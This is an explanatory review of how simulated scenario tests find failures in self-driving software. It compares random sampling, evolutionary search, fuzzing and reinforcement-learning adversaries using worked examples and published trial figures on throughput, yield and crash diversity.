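# Automated search, random generation and expert-written tests for finding failures in autonomous driving: what comparisons show

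## What is being compared, and what counts as a failure found?

Developers of self-driving systems test their software in simulated traffic before and alongside trials on public roads, because road driving alone takes too long. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that a system would need to drive more than 11 billion miles to show, with 95% confidence, that it is 20% safer than an average human driver. A simulator lets testers stage dangerous situations directly, but they still have to choose which situations to run. They can draw them at random, ask experts to write them, or use an algorithm that learns from earlier runs to choose them. Which approach finds failures most efficiently depends partly on the definitions of "random", "failure" and "efficiently", which differ between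 research groups.

### One test from start to finish

A scenario is a simulated traffic situation defined by a set of parameters. In an invented example, a car drives along a straight, dry road at midday, and a pedestrian standing two metres from the edge of its lane starts to cross. Only three parameters vary: the car's speed (20 to 60 km/h), the pedestrian's walking speed (0.5 to 2.5 m/s), and the distance between the car and the crossing point when the pedestrian starts to cross (25 to 65 m). In the terms Zhong and colleagues adopt, the verbal description is a functional scenario, the description with its parameter ranges is a logical scenario, and one choice of exact values is a concrete scenario. A test is one run of a concrete scenario.

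Suppose the car is travelling at 54 km/h, and a pedestrian starts crossing at 1.6 m/s when the car is 30 m away. The simulator places both and then advances in short time steps. At each step it computes what the car's sensors would register and passes this to the system under test, which is the driving software or some part of it, such as an emergency brake. The software returns steering and braking commands, and the simulator updates the positions accordingly. The car covers 15 m every second. If the software starts to brake one second after the pedestrian sets off, 15 m remain, but a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 16 m to stop. It hits the pedestrian at roughly 14 km/h. If it had braked half a second sooner, it would have stopped about 6 m before reaching the pedestrian.

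An oracle is the rule that decides whether a test ended in failure. Under the rule "any collision", this test fails, but other rules are broader. Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested a driving agent in CARLA, an open-source simulator of urban traffic. They recorded a crash whenever the car collided or did not reach its destination within 200 steps, so a car that never left a junction also counted as a crash. They then kept only crashes in scenarios that a second, independently trained driving agent completed. This is one way to count only valid failures, meaning failures in scenarios that a competent system could have handled.

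The choice of oracle largely determines how many failures are counted. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) breaks down the results of 1,000 runs of DriveFuzz, a tool that generates driving tests automatically. At least one oracle signalled a failure in 169 runs. Running a red light was labelled in 150 runs, leaving the lane in 76, a collision in 23 and getting stuck in 10 (one run can carry several labels). The failure share is therefore 16.9% if the tester counts every violation and 2.3% if the tester counts only collisions. The labels also contain errors. A manual audit disagreed with them in 13 of the 169 cases and marked 19 as uncertain.

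An oracle only determines whether a test failed. Many methods also need a fitness function, a numerical measure of how close a test came to failure, to distinguish a near miss from an uneventful run. For the crossing, this could be the smallest gap between the car and the pedestrian.

### Three ways of producing tests

Random generation draws each test from a fixed distribution and ignores the results of earlier tests. Guided search covers any automated method that uses earlier results to choose the next tests, including evolutionary search, fuzzing and reinforcement learning. If the car stopped just short of a pedestrian at 54 km/h, a guided search might try 56 km/h next.

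In an expert-written test, a person chooses the content using knowledge of traffic, accidents or requirements. *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* (Schütt, Ransiek and colleagues, 2023) describes experts who draw the sequence of events as pictures or model it directly in simulation software. Regulators also write tests. European Union rules that took effect in August 2022 call for a minimum set of traffic scenarios and define the minimum tests for some functions, including lane keeping.

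These categories overlap, because random generation and guided search also depend on human choices. In the invented crossing, a person set the car's speed range at 20 to 60 km/h, and both methods search only within that range. If the software fails only at 70 km/h, neither method will find the failure.

A comparison gives each method the same budget, such as a number of tests, simulator steps or hours. When the budget is in hours, methods differ in both throughput (the number of tests they complete) and yield (the share of those tests that reveal a failure the tester counts as new). The number of new failures is throughput times yield. Kang and colleagues gave each method 12 hours. In CARLA, random generation completed an average of 2,377 tests with a yield of 6.6%, which gives 157 new failures.

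### What "random" can mean

The simplest baseline draws every parameter uniformly from its range. Suppose the software in the crossing example fails whenever the car drives faster than 50 km/h, the pedestrian walks at 1.5 to 1.9 m/s, and the distance is under 33 m. These conditions cover a quarter of the range for car speed and a fifth of the range for each of the other two parameters. The failure rate p, the probability that one randomly generated test fails, is then 1/4 × 1/5 × 1/5, or one in a hundred.

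The same three parameters could instead be drawn from recorded traffic, where perhaps only one car in 50 exceeds 50 km/h, one pedestrian in 100 sets off with a car that close, and one in five walks at the critical pace. If these are independent, p drops to one in 25,000, although the software and its weakness are unchanged.

Real failure rates can differ by much more than that. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) simulated highway traffic using data from instrumented cars in Michigan. Every simulated second, each surrounding vehicle randomly chose one of 33 manoeuvres (a lane change to either side or one of 31 accelerations), with probabilities based on how often human drivers made each one in similar situations. Each test covered 400 m. The better of the two driving models tested had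 an accident every 1.54 million miles, or about once in six million tests. The researchers then made a nearby vehicle occasionally perform a dangerous manoeuvre, at moments chosen using a model of the tested car's likely behaviour. The same driving model now crashed in 4.6% of tests. Kang and colleagues, by contrast, measured a failure rate of 7.2% for their agent in 1,000 random CARLA configurations without hostile traffic. A failure rate depends on the system, the distribution of tests and the oracle together, so we can learn little about the system from the rate alone.

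Another baseline, common where the competing method is reinforcement learning, chooses a random action at each time step. For example, the pedestrian stops, walks or runs with equal probability every half second, rather than moving at a speed fixed at the start. A failure that depends on six particular choices then occurs on average once in 3^6 = 729 tests, and each further choice it depends on makes it three times rarer. The probabilities need not be equal. Testers can set them from expert knowledge or learn them from real-world data, as Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* notes.

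Evenly spread sampling is a different sort of variation because it changes how tests relate to one another. Latin hypercube sampling with 100 tests cuts each parameter range into 100 equal slices and arranges the tests so that every slice contains exactly one. Each test still fails with the probability p of uniform sampling, but the tests can no longer bunch together by chance. A related family, adaptive random testing, generates several random candidates and runs the one farthest from all tests already run. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* that inputs that make software fail tend to cluster in contiguous regions, so a point far from the passing tests is more likely to fail than a point beside them. The technique is close to guided search because it uses the positions of earlier tests, and calculating the distances takes time that could be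 used to run more tests with plain random generation.

### How long random generation takes

The arithmetic for independent draws is short. One test passes with probability 1 − p, so N tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^N, and the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

On average, it takes 1/p tests to find the first failure. *Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing* (2023) gives both formulas, and *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (2019) adds that the average applies when the tester may draw the same test twice. Evenly spread sampling therefore needs a separate calculation.

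The number of tests, N, that gives a 95% chance of at least one success satisfies (1 − p)^N = 0.05, so N = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, N is about 3/p. The last column below gives the time needed at 18 seconds per test, roughly the pace of random generation in the CARLA trial by Kang and colleagues.

| Failure rate p | Mean wait (tests) | Chance of a failure within 1,000 tests | Tests for a 95% chance | Time for a 95% chance |
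|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | over 99.99% | 299 | 1.5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 63% | 2,995 | 15 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | about 3 million | 1.7 years |

If one random scenario in a hundred produces a failure, random generation finds one quickly, and a more sophisticated method can save little time. Random generation is close to useless on a single machine when the rate is one in a million. Much of the disagreement between published comparisons probably comes from differences in how rare failures were in each experiment.

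The mean wait of 1/p tests is also a poor guide to any single campaign. The chance of seeing a failure within that many tests is only about 63%, and one campaign in twenty will need at least three times as many. A tester who has run N random tests without a failure can rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above roughly 3/N.

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, point out that the safer a system becomes, the less each further test reveals about its remaining weaknesses. If the probability p of a failure in each test halves, the expected number of tests needed to find one doubles.

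Finding one failure takes far fewer tests than measuring how often failures occur. For a driving model with a one in six million chance of an accident per test, about 19 million tests give a 95% chance of seeing an accident. Feng and colleagues needed 141 million tests in unaltered traffic to estimate that model's accident rate to within 30% either way. The two tasks call for different methods, and a method that is good at finding failures may not give a usable estimate of their frequency.

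### Four outcomes that pass for efficiency

Time to first failure suits a developer who stops to repair the software as soon as a test fails. Researchers measure it in tests or in seconds, and only the measure in seconds includes the time a method spends choosing its tests. Huang and colleagues found that 73% of 131 empirical studies of adaptive random testing measured it in tests.

Driving researchers more often report the number of failures found within the budget. Zhong and colleagues classify 22 of the 32 works in their survey as attempts to find more failing scenarios. The weakness of this count is that one fault can produce any number of failures. Following safety standards, *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a system to fail, and a failure as what happens when the fault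 takes effect. Engineers repair faults, so if late braking is the only fault in the crossing example, two hundred collisions lead to the same repair as one.

Counting unique failures is meant to correct for this, but how well it does so depends on the rule for telling failures apart. Kang and colleagues treat two crashes as distinct if they came from different starting scenarios or if the trajectories differ. This lenient rule produces counts in the hundreds. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Conflicts to Collisions*, sort collisions into types by the vehicles' trajectories and actions, and their best run on a straight road found 12 types. According to Zhong and colleagues, other researchers require a minimum distance between the scenario parameters or judge by eye.

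Coverage of the failing region is the share of all failing parameter combinations that the tests have come near. It matters to anyone who wants to know where a system is unsafe, but it is the hardest of the four to measure because nobody knows the true region in advance. Studies therefore use substitutes, such as the number of clusters among the failures.

These measures can give conflicting results, as an invented example shows. Two methods each run 1,000 tests on the crossing scenario, where p is one in a hundred. To measure coverage, the tester divides the failing region into 20 equal cells and counts those that contain at least one failure. The figures for random generation are the averages expected from probability theory. The figures for guided search are made up, and assume that it spends roughly its first 100 tests outside the failing region, then finds a failure and keeps testing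 near it.

| Outcome | Random generation | Guided search | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests until first failure | 100 | 130 | Random generation |
| Failures | 10 | 200 | Guided search |
| Unique failures (different trajectories) | 10 | 60 | Guided search |
| Cells of the failing region reached | 8 of 20 | 3 of 20 | Random generation |

If the tester counted at most one unique failure per cell, the third row would be 8 against 3, and the ranking would reverse again with no new tests.

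Chen and colleagues compared two existing guided searches, AV-Fuzzer and MOSAT, on Apollo, the open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. Each method had three runs of 1,600 search steps, and their ranking depended on the measure. AV-Fuzzer found more collisions in total (302 against 266), but MOSAT found more types of collision (9 against 5) and reached its first collision sooner, after 7 steps on average against 13. The difference in steps to the first collision is the least certain of these results, because there were only three runs and the number of steps varies a lot between runs. The researchers' own method, for example, needed 8 steps in one run and 16 in another.

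## How does a guided search work, and when should it beat random generation?

Guided searches differ in what they carry over from one test to the next. An evolutionary search keeps a fixed-size group of promising tests, a fuzzer keeps a growing collection of them, and reinforcement learning keeps estimates of which actions lead to failures. Random generation keeps nothing, so it spends no time choosing tests but cannot raise the share of tests that fail.

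### Evolutionary search

Researchers often test driving systems with NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm from 2002. *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?* (Sorokin, Safin and Nejati, 2024) applies it to an industrial system that parks a car without a driver. In the test scenario, a pedestrian steps out from behind an object and crosses the car's path. The search varies the car's speed (0.3 to 3 m/s), the pedestrian's speed (0.5 to 2 m/s) and the moment the pedestrian starts to move (0 to 5 seconds).

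The search begins with a population of 40 tests, which Latin hypercube sampling spreads over the three ranges. The simulator runs each test and returns two fitness values. One is the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian, adjusted so that a pedestrian in front of the car scores as more dangerous. The other is the car's speed at that moment. Both values are needed because a car that creeps up to a pedestrian and stops 30 cm away is harmless, and so is a car that drives fast along an empty lane. The oracle reports a failure only when both values cross a threshold.

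With two fitness values there is often no single best test, so NSGA-II ranks tests by Pareto dominance. One test dominates another if it is at least as good on every fitness value and better on at least one. In an invented example, test A comes within 0.5 m of the pedestrian at 1 m/s, test B within 0.8 m at 2 m/s, and test C within 0.9 m at 0.8 m/s. A and B both dominate C, since each is closer and faster, but neither dominates the other. NSGA-II gives the top rank to every test that no other test dominates, then sets those tests aside and ranks the rest the same way. Among tests of equal rank, it first selects those whose fitness values are farthest from their neighbours', which keeps the population from narrowing to one kind of near miss.

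To create new tests, the algorithm repeatedly draws two tests from the population and selects the better one as a parent. Crossover mixes the values of two parents, for example by taking the car's speed from one and the pedestrian's speed and timing from the other. Mutation then changes some values slightly. Sorokin and colleagues set the crossover rate to 0.6 and the mutation rate to one in three, so mutation alters about one of the three parameters in each new test. The simulator runs the 40 new tests, and the algorithm keeps the best 40 from the old and new tests combined. Fifty such generations use 2,000 tests.

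### Fuzzing

Fuzzing comes from software security, where testers feed a program altered inputs until it crashes. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2022) adapted it to systems that make a series of decisions, including two driving agents in CARLA. The fuzzer alters one input at a time and keeps each promising result, instead of producing inputs in generations.

Each input sets the starting positions and angles of 100 vehicles, including the tested car. The first inputs, called seeds, come from two hours of random sampling. The fuzzer estimates an "energy" for each seed by shifting the starting positions slightly, running the scenario again, and dividing the change in the driving agent's total reward by the size of the shift. The reward rises with progress along the route and drops with collisions and traffic violations. A high energy means that a small change in the starting positions changes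 the reward a lot.

For the next 12 hours, the fuzzer repeats one loop. It picks a seed with probability proportional to the seed's energy, adds small random changes, checks that the simulator accepts the result, and runs it. If the car collides, the fuzzer records a failure. Otherwise, it keeps the altered input as a new seed if the total reward fell below that of the parent seed, or if the run produced a sequence of situations unlike earlier ones.

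The second kind of feedback comes from a statistical model of all earlier sequences. In an example from Pang and colleagues, a new sequence has a density of 0.008 under the model, below the threshold of 0.01, so the fuzzer keeps it and updates the model. Similar sequences then have a density of about 0.048 and no longer count as new.

The fuzzer keeps a mutation that brings the car slightly closer to a collision and uses it as the starting point for the next one. Small changes can therefore add up, and the fuzzer can reach a failure ten small steps from any of the original seeds. Keeping an input takes extra simulation, because the fuzzer must run at least one more scenario to estimate the input's energy.

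### Reinforcement learning

NSGA-II and MDPFuzz set the scenario before the simulator starts. Reinforcement learning can instead train an adversary that changes the surroundings while the tested car is driving. Ul Haq, Shin and Briand (2022) built such an adversary, MORLOT, in *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems*. They used it to test Transfuser, then the highest-ranked publicly available system on CARLA's leaderboard.

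At each time step, the adversary reads the position, speed and acceleration of the tested car and of the car in front, the direction and speed of one pedestrian, and the levels of bad weather, fog and light. It then makes one small change, such as adjusting the throttle of the car in front by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the pedestrian's speed by 0.05 m/s, or the fog by 2.5 points out of 100. The changes are small because sudden jumps would be unrealistic. Ul Haq and colleagues also restricted the adversary by hand so that it could not succeed by making the pedestrian run into the car.

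The reward tells the adversary how dangerous the situation has become. For a collision it is 1/d, where d is the distance to the other road user on a scale from 0 to 1, and an actual violation earns 1,000,000. MORLOT learns with a table that holds, for every state s and action a, an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to come. The standard rule corrects the estimate after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

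Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is taken over all actions a′ available in that state. The learning rate α sets how far each update moves the estimate, and γ sets the weight given to future rewards. When a run ends in a collision, the large reward first raises the estimate for the final action. In later runs, the estimates for the actions leading up to it rise too. The adversary can thus learn to take actions that earn no immediate reward but help set up a collision. Ul Haq and colleagues describe one such sequence: rain, thicker fog, a car in front that pulls away so that the tested car speeds up, and then hard braking.

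MORLOT searches for violations of six requirements at once, such as staying in lane and avoiding pedestrians, and keeps a separate table for each. At every step it follows the table for whichever requirement is closest to being violated but hasn't been yet. Occasionally it takes a random action to try alternatives. Adaptive stress testing, a related method, also trains an adversary but favours likely disturbances over unlikely ones.

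### Throughput times yield

Let N be a method's throughput, F the number of new failures it finds, and y = F/N its yield, so that

F = N × y.

This identity splits any claimed advantage into two parts that a tester can measure. A guided search (g) finds more than random generation (r) when N_g × y_g exceeds N_r × y_r, or

y_g / y_r > N_r / N_g.

The right-hand side is the break-even yield ratio: how many times higher the search's yield must be to make up for its lower throughput.

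In an invented example, random generation runs 2,400 tests in 12 hours, or one every 18 seconds, and 1% of them reveal a new failure, so it finds 24. A guided search takes 24 seconds per test, so it runs 1,800 tests in the same time, and with a yield of 2% it finds 36. To break even, the search needed a yield 1.33 times that of random generation (2,400/1,800), and its yield was twice as high. The two methods would find the same number of failures if the search took 36 seconds per test, half of them spent choosing the test.

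The yield in this calculation is an average over the whole campaign, including the time before the search has learned anything. Suppose the search's first 600 tests fail no more often than random ones. They reveal 6 failures, so the other 1,200 tests must have a yield of 2.5% to bring the total to 36. After four hours, random generation leads by 8 failures to 6. The search catches up only after about five hours and ten minutes, so random generation would still be ahead at the end of a five-hour trial.

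Kang and colleagues tested the driving agent in CARLA and an agent that controls BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot on rough ground. The table compares their results for random generation, an updated version of MDPFuzz, and QDFuzz, a search that aims for failures with different behaviours. The ratios are calculated from the counts and yields they report.

| Simulator | Method | Tests in 12 hours | Yield | Break-even ratio | Actual ratio | New failures |
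|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BipedalWalker | Random generation | 444,764 | 1.81% | | | 8,026 |
| BipedalWalker | MDPFuzz | 359,301 | 3.32% | 1.24 | 1.83 | 11,945 |
| BipedalWalker | QDFuzz | 131,919 | 5.56% | 3.37 | 3.07 | 7,330 |
| CARLA | Random generation | 2,377 | 6.61% | | | 157 |
| CARLA | MDPFuzz | 1,909 | 15.19% | 1.25 | 2.30 | 291 |
| CARLA | QDFuzz | 2,175 | 9.02% | 1.09 | 1.36 | 195 |

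On the walking robot, QDFuzz had three times the yield of random generation but found fewer failures, because it ran less than a third as many tests. In CARLA its yield was only 1.4 times as high, yet it found more failures, probably because a CARLA test takes so long that the time spent on guidance hardly matters. Kang and colleagues instead attribute its better rank in CARLA to the complexity of driving, which they think makes guidance more important, but guidance raised the yield more on the robot. The CARLA figures are also much less certain. Over five runs, the standard deviation of the number of failures was 55% of the mean for MDPFuzz and 68% for QDFuzz.

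### What raises or lowers the yield ratio

The share of random tests that fail, p, limits how much any search can gain. No method can have a yield above 100%, so a search can find at most 1/p times as many failures per test as random generation. If half of all random tests fail, even a perfect search can only double the yield, and modest overhead per test uses up much of that gain. The limit rises to 100 times if one test in a hundred fails, and to a million times if one in a million does. A small failing region therefore leaves plenty of room for improvement, but it is also hard to find, because the search has to reach it from passing tests using only the fitness function as a guide.

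Suppose a failure occurs only if six parameters each lie in a particular tenth of their range. Random generation needs a million tests on average to find it. If the fitness function showed separately whether each parameter was right, a search could settle them one at a time, with ten tests each, and would need about 60. No real fitness function is that clear, but the example shows why search can improve most on random generation when a failure depends on many parameters at once. The total number of parameters matters much less. If only two of 66 parameters affect the outcome, and each must lie in a particular tenth of its range, a random test has a one in a hundred chance of producing the failure, whatever the values of the other 64.

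With few parameters, random tests already lie close together. Sorokin and colleagues mapped the failing region of the parking scenario by dividing each of its three ranges into 25 values and running all 15,625 combinations, which took about 43 hours. To compare how well the methods covered this region, rather than how many failures they found, they measured the distance from each failing grid point to the nearest failure a method had found. With 2,000 tests each, NSGA-II did worse than random generation under the loosest of three oracles and equally well under the two stricter ones. Such a grid is impossible for the driving agent that Kang and colleagues tested, where the methods vary 63 parameters, because even two values for each would give about 9 × 10^18 combinations.

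Guidance fails when the fitness function is flat. If it only records whether a test passed, every passing test gets the same score, so a search that has not yet found a failure has no basis for choosing between tests. The search is then unguided but still takes more computation per test. If it also makes only small mutations, it can use much of its budget near starting points where nothing fails. *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (2025), a replication study on general software, analysed 7,029 branches, the points where a program can take one path or another. It found that flat areas hurt the search and that true-or-false conditions were one source of them. Whether the car ran a red light is one such condition, but a tester can often replace it with a graded measure, such as the car's speed at the stop line while the light is red.

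A misleading fitness function can hurt a search more than a flat one. In the invented crossing where the software fails only at walking speeds of 1.5 to 1.9 m/s, suppose that a pedestrian at 2.5 m/s clears the lane just before the car passes, with a gap of 20 cm, while at 1.4 m/s the car stops a metre short. A search that minimises the gap will then concentrate on fast walkers and move away from the failures.

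Guidance can also produce a lower yield than random generation. SeqDivFuzz, another method in the trial by Kang and colleagues, cuts tests short when they resemble earlier ones, to favour new situations. In CARLA its yield was 3.8%, compared with 6.6% for random generation, although its results varied widely between runs. Kang and colleagues suggest that reaching new situations is only weakly related to reaching crashes.

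Slow simulation favours search, because choosing a test then takes little time compared with running it. If a simulation takes s seconds and choosing the test takes o seconds, search must find 1 + o/s times as many failures per test as random generation to break even. SeqDivFuzz needed about 5.8 seconds per test on the walking robot, where a random test takes a tenth of a second, so its break-even ratio was 60. In CARLA, it needed 21 seconds per test and random generation needed 18, so the ratio was only 1.15. Pang and colleagues found the same contrast within one method. The fuzzer's calculations took 0.55 of 12 hours with a CARLA agent, but 9.15 of 12 hours on a fast simulator of aircraft collision avoidance. If random generation could use all 12 hours for simulation, the break-even ratios would be about 1.05 and 4.2.

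Low overhead does not help a guided search if the guidance fails to raise the yield. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) introduced CureFuzz, a fuzzer that needs 0.008 seconds of analysis per test in CARLA, compared with 0.855 seconds for MDPFuzz. But in the trial by Kang and colleagues, CureFuzz had a yield of 6.3% in CARLA, slightly below that of random generation.

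Slow simulation also hurts search, because it leaves few tests to learn from. Simulations in the MORLOT study took five minutes on average. At that pace, one machine completes 144 tests in 12 hours, fewer than four generations of NSGA-II with a population of 40. Reinforcement learning is less affected because it receives a reward at every time step instead of one result per run. Some developers avoid the problem by screening tests with a surrogate model, a faster approximation of the simulator.

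### How much more may a test cost?

The break-even ratio takes the two yields as given. In *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, Böhme and Paul (2015) worked out how the yields change over time for an idealised pair of methods. They divide all possible inputs into k classes, z of which reveal errors. The inputs in a class either all pass or all reveal the same error. A random test takes one unit of time and may land in a class an earlier test has already visited. A systematic test takes c units, because the method first analyses the program, but it always lands in a new class.

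If all classes are the same size, the expected number of errors found after n units of time is

systematic testing: z × n / (ck)

random testing: z × [1 − (1 − 1/k)^n].

The systematic method finds errors at a steady rate. Random testing starts faster but slows down as more of its tests fall in classes already tested. Böhme and Paul give an example with 1,000 classes, 15 errors and c = 2. After 800 units of time, random testing has found about 8.2 errors and the systematic method 6. Both have found 12 after 1,600 units, and the systematic method finds the last error by 2,000.

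Setting the two expressions equal gives the highest cost at which the systematic method keeps up:

c₀ = (n/k) / [1 − (1 − 1/k)^n].

In the example, the limit c₀ is 1.45 for a budget of 800 units and 2 for a budget of 1,600, so a longer campaign can justify a slower method. Unequal classes can raise the limit much more. When Böhme and Paul simulated a few huge classes and many tiny ones, with errors more likely in the tiny ones, random testing found fewer than 3 of 20 errors in 10,000 tests. The systematic method could then take up to 100 times as long per test and still find as many errors.

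They also propose a hybrid that starts with random testing and switches to the systematic method once the expected wait for a new class exceeds c. With 1,000 equal classes and c = 2, it switches after finding 500 classes, which takes about 690 random tests. The hybrid visits every class in about 1,700 units of time, compared with 2,000 for the systematic method alone. NSGA-II and MDPFuzz also begin with random or evenly spread tests, but they switch after a fixed number of tests or hours, regardless of the rate of discovery.

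Several assumptions behind these results fit driving simulation poorly. The systematic method must know the boundaries between classes. For a driving system, that means the border between passing and failing scenarios, which is much of what testing is meant to find. Böhme and Paul acknowledge that real methods are less effective than their ideal one, so they must spend less time on each test to remain more efficient than random generation.

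The scale is also different. If a tester approximates the classes by dividing each of six parameters into ten slices, there are a million classes. With 2,000 tests and classes of equal size, c₀ is then 1.001. Random testing hardly ever repeats a class, so a method whose only advantage is avoiding repeats is worthwhile only if it takes almost no extra effort.

Böhme and Paul treat c as constant, but analysis can take longer with every test. Pang and colleagues timed a simple check for whether a run is new, which compares it with every stored run. The check took 5 seconds with 100 stored runs and 54 seconds with 1,000, more than four times as long as an average test in their CARLA trial. Their statistical model takes a constant 0.25 seconds.

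The model also assumes that the same test always gives the same result, so testing a class once is enough to show whether it fails. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found that repeated CARLA runs with identical starting conditions varied significantly, mainly because of collisions and the load on the computer. Variation after a collision doesn't change the verdict, but earlier variation can turn a pass into a failure.

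Estimates of how often a test's result changes between runs vary widely. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of tests have inconsistent outcomes, depending on the definition of failure. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which a third of driving scenarios in CARLA were potentially inconsistent. If a scenario fails in only half of its runs, a method that runs it once will miss the failure half the time, so when random testing repeats a scenario, it can catch a failure that an earlier run missed. Inconsistent results can also cause a guided search to keep a poor test or discard a good one because of a single unusual run.

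The largest mismatch favours guided search. The systematic method picks its next class at random from those it has not visited, so in the example with 15 errors in 1,000 classes, its expected yield stays at 1.5% throughout. A search with an informative fitness function can direct its tests towards failures and raise its yield well above 1.5%, so the limit c₀ does not apply to it.

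## What do head-to-head trials against random generation find?

Trials against random generation test whether a fitness function helps a search find more failures in a real driving system. The broadest recent trial, by Kang and colleagues, compared random generation with five fuzzers developed by other groups. Each method had five 12-hour runs on the same hardware, with the settings its developers recommend. The system under test in CARLA was Roach, a driving agent trained by reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues chose agents that seldom fail in random tests, because differences between methods can be hard to see when an agent fails very easily.

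Two of the fuzzers differ from those described so far. CureFuzz favours scenarios for which a neural network makes poor predictions, which it treats as a sign of novelty. G-Model trains a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators, on ordinary tests and then adjusts it to produce unusual ones. The version of MDPFuzz used had been revised after a replication study.

The table shows the averages for CARLA, with the standard deviation of the crash count as a percentage of its mean. The last two columns give the number of groups of similar crashes, based on starting conditions and trajectory respectively.

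| Method | Tests | Unique crashes | Yield | Input groups | Trajectory groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 1,909 | 291 (±55%) | 15.2% | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | 2,175 | 195 (±68%) | 9.0% | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 2,380 | 188 (±9%) | 7.9% | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| Random generation | 2,377 | 157 (±4.5%) | 6.6% | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| CureFuzz | 2,217 | 140 (±42%) | 6.3% | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 2,067 | 77 (±67%) | 3.8% | 10.0 | 8.4 |

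Three fuzzers found more crashes than random generation and two found fewer. The best found 85% more, and the worst found about half as many. G-Model found 20% more, a much smaller lead than MDPFuzz's, but G-Model's lead varied far less from run to run.

MDPFuzz found more failures than random generation while running a fifth fewer tests, so its lead comes entirely from finding more failures per test. Kang and colleagues attribute its performance largely to computational efficiency and fast exploration, but in CARLA it ran the fewest tests of all six methods. Their explanation fits the comparison with slower fuzzers on the walking robot, but not the lead over random generation, which ran more tests than MDPFuzz on every task.

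### How soon the crashes came, and how varied they were

Kang and colleagues also report the area under the curve of cumulative crashes against time. Dividing this area by the 12-hour run time gives the average cumulative crash count over the run: 135 for MDPFuzz, 95 for G-Model, 83 for QDFuzz, 78 for random generation, 68 for CureFuzz and 33 for SeqDivFuzz. A method that finds crashes at a constant rate averages half its final total, and random generation's average was almost exactly half (78 of 157).

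QDFuzz finished with 24% more crashes than random generation, but its running total, averaged over the whole run, was only 6% higher. That average was 42% of its final total, where a constant rate would give about 50%, so its crashes came disproportionately late. A tester with a budget of a few hours might have seen no benefit from it. G-Model found crashes at a nearly constant rate, and its average running total was higher than QDFuzz's, although its final total was slightly lower.

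The methods rank very differently on diversity. Kang and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to group each method's crashes, once by the test's settings (input groups) and once by what happened during the test (trajectory groups). MDPFuzz found the most crashes, but they fell into only two trajectory groups in every run, while the 157 crashes from random generation fell into about six. CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz found the fewest crashes but had the most input groups.

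Many of these scores are exactly 2.0 with no variation between runs, which suggests that two is the lowest score the clustering can give. Random generation scored 2.0 for input groups on all three tasks in the trial, although it draws from the whole range of settings. Evenly scattered points form no clear clusters, so a low input score can mean either that the crashes are all alike or that they are spread out evenly. The trajectory score is more informative here, because crashes can differ in kind even when their settings form no clear groups.

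Very few starting scenarios led to crashes under more than one method, so a tester who ran two methods would probably find more crashes than with either alone. Kang and colleagues recommend pairing a fuzzer that finds many crashes, such as MDPFuzz, with one that aims for variety, such as QDFuzz.

### How the ranking changes with the task

The same six methods also tested the walking robot and MountainCar, a simple control problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. MDPFuzz was the best fuzzer each time, and its advantage grew with the complexity of the task.

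| Task | Parameters varied | Time per random test | MDPFuzz crashes ÷ random crashes | Rank of random generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 1 | 0.07 seconds | 1.02 | 2nd of 6 |
| BipedalWalker | 15 | 0.10 seconds | 1.49 | 2nd of 6 |
| CARLA | 63 | 18 seconds | 1.85 | 4th of 6 |

MountainCar has only one parameter to vary, and random generation ran more than 600,000 tests on it, so guiding the search could find few additional crashes. Random generation found 5,731 crashes, compared with 5,861 for MDPFuzz and between 1,045 and 1,210 for the three slowest fuzzers.

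Both complexity and test duration change down the table, with a CARLA test taking about 200 times as long as the others. G-Model's results reflect both changes. On the walking robot, it ran 23% as many tests as random generation and found 57% as many crashes per test, so it found only about an eighth as many crashes overall. In CARLA, it ran the same number of tests as random generation and found 1.2 times as many crashes per test. The slow simulation removed G-Model's disadvantage in the number of tests it could run, and its guidance also worked better.

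CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz did poorly on the two simpler tasks partly because they ran out of starting scenarios, which both methods discard as they go. This happened within four hours on MountainCar and eight hours on the robot, so their totals reflect unused time as well as slow calculation. CureFuzz started the robot task with 1,000 scenarios and found exactly 1,000 crashes in every run, which suggests that it drops a scenario after one crash. A developer could keep both methods running longer by giving them more starting scenarios, so these results are a weak guide to what they could do with a full 12 hours.

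### Reinforcement learning against another guided search

Some recent trials do not include random generation. Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, compared two guided methods on cars with adaptive cruise control and an automatic lane-changing rule. An adversarial vehicle at the front succeeds if it causes an accident among the cars behind it without having one itself.

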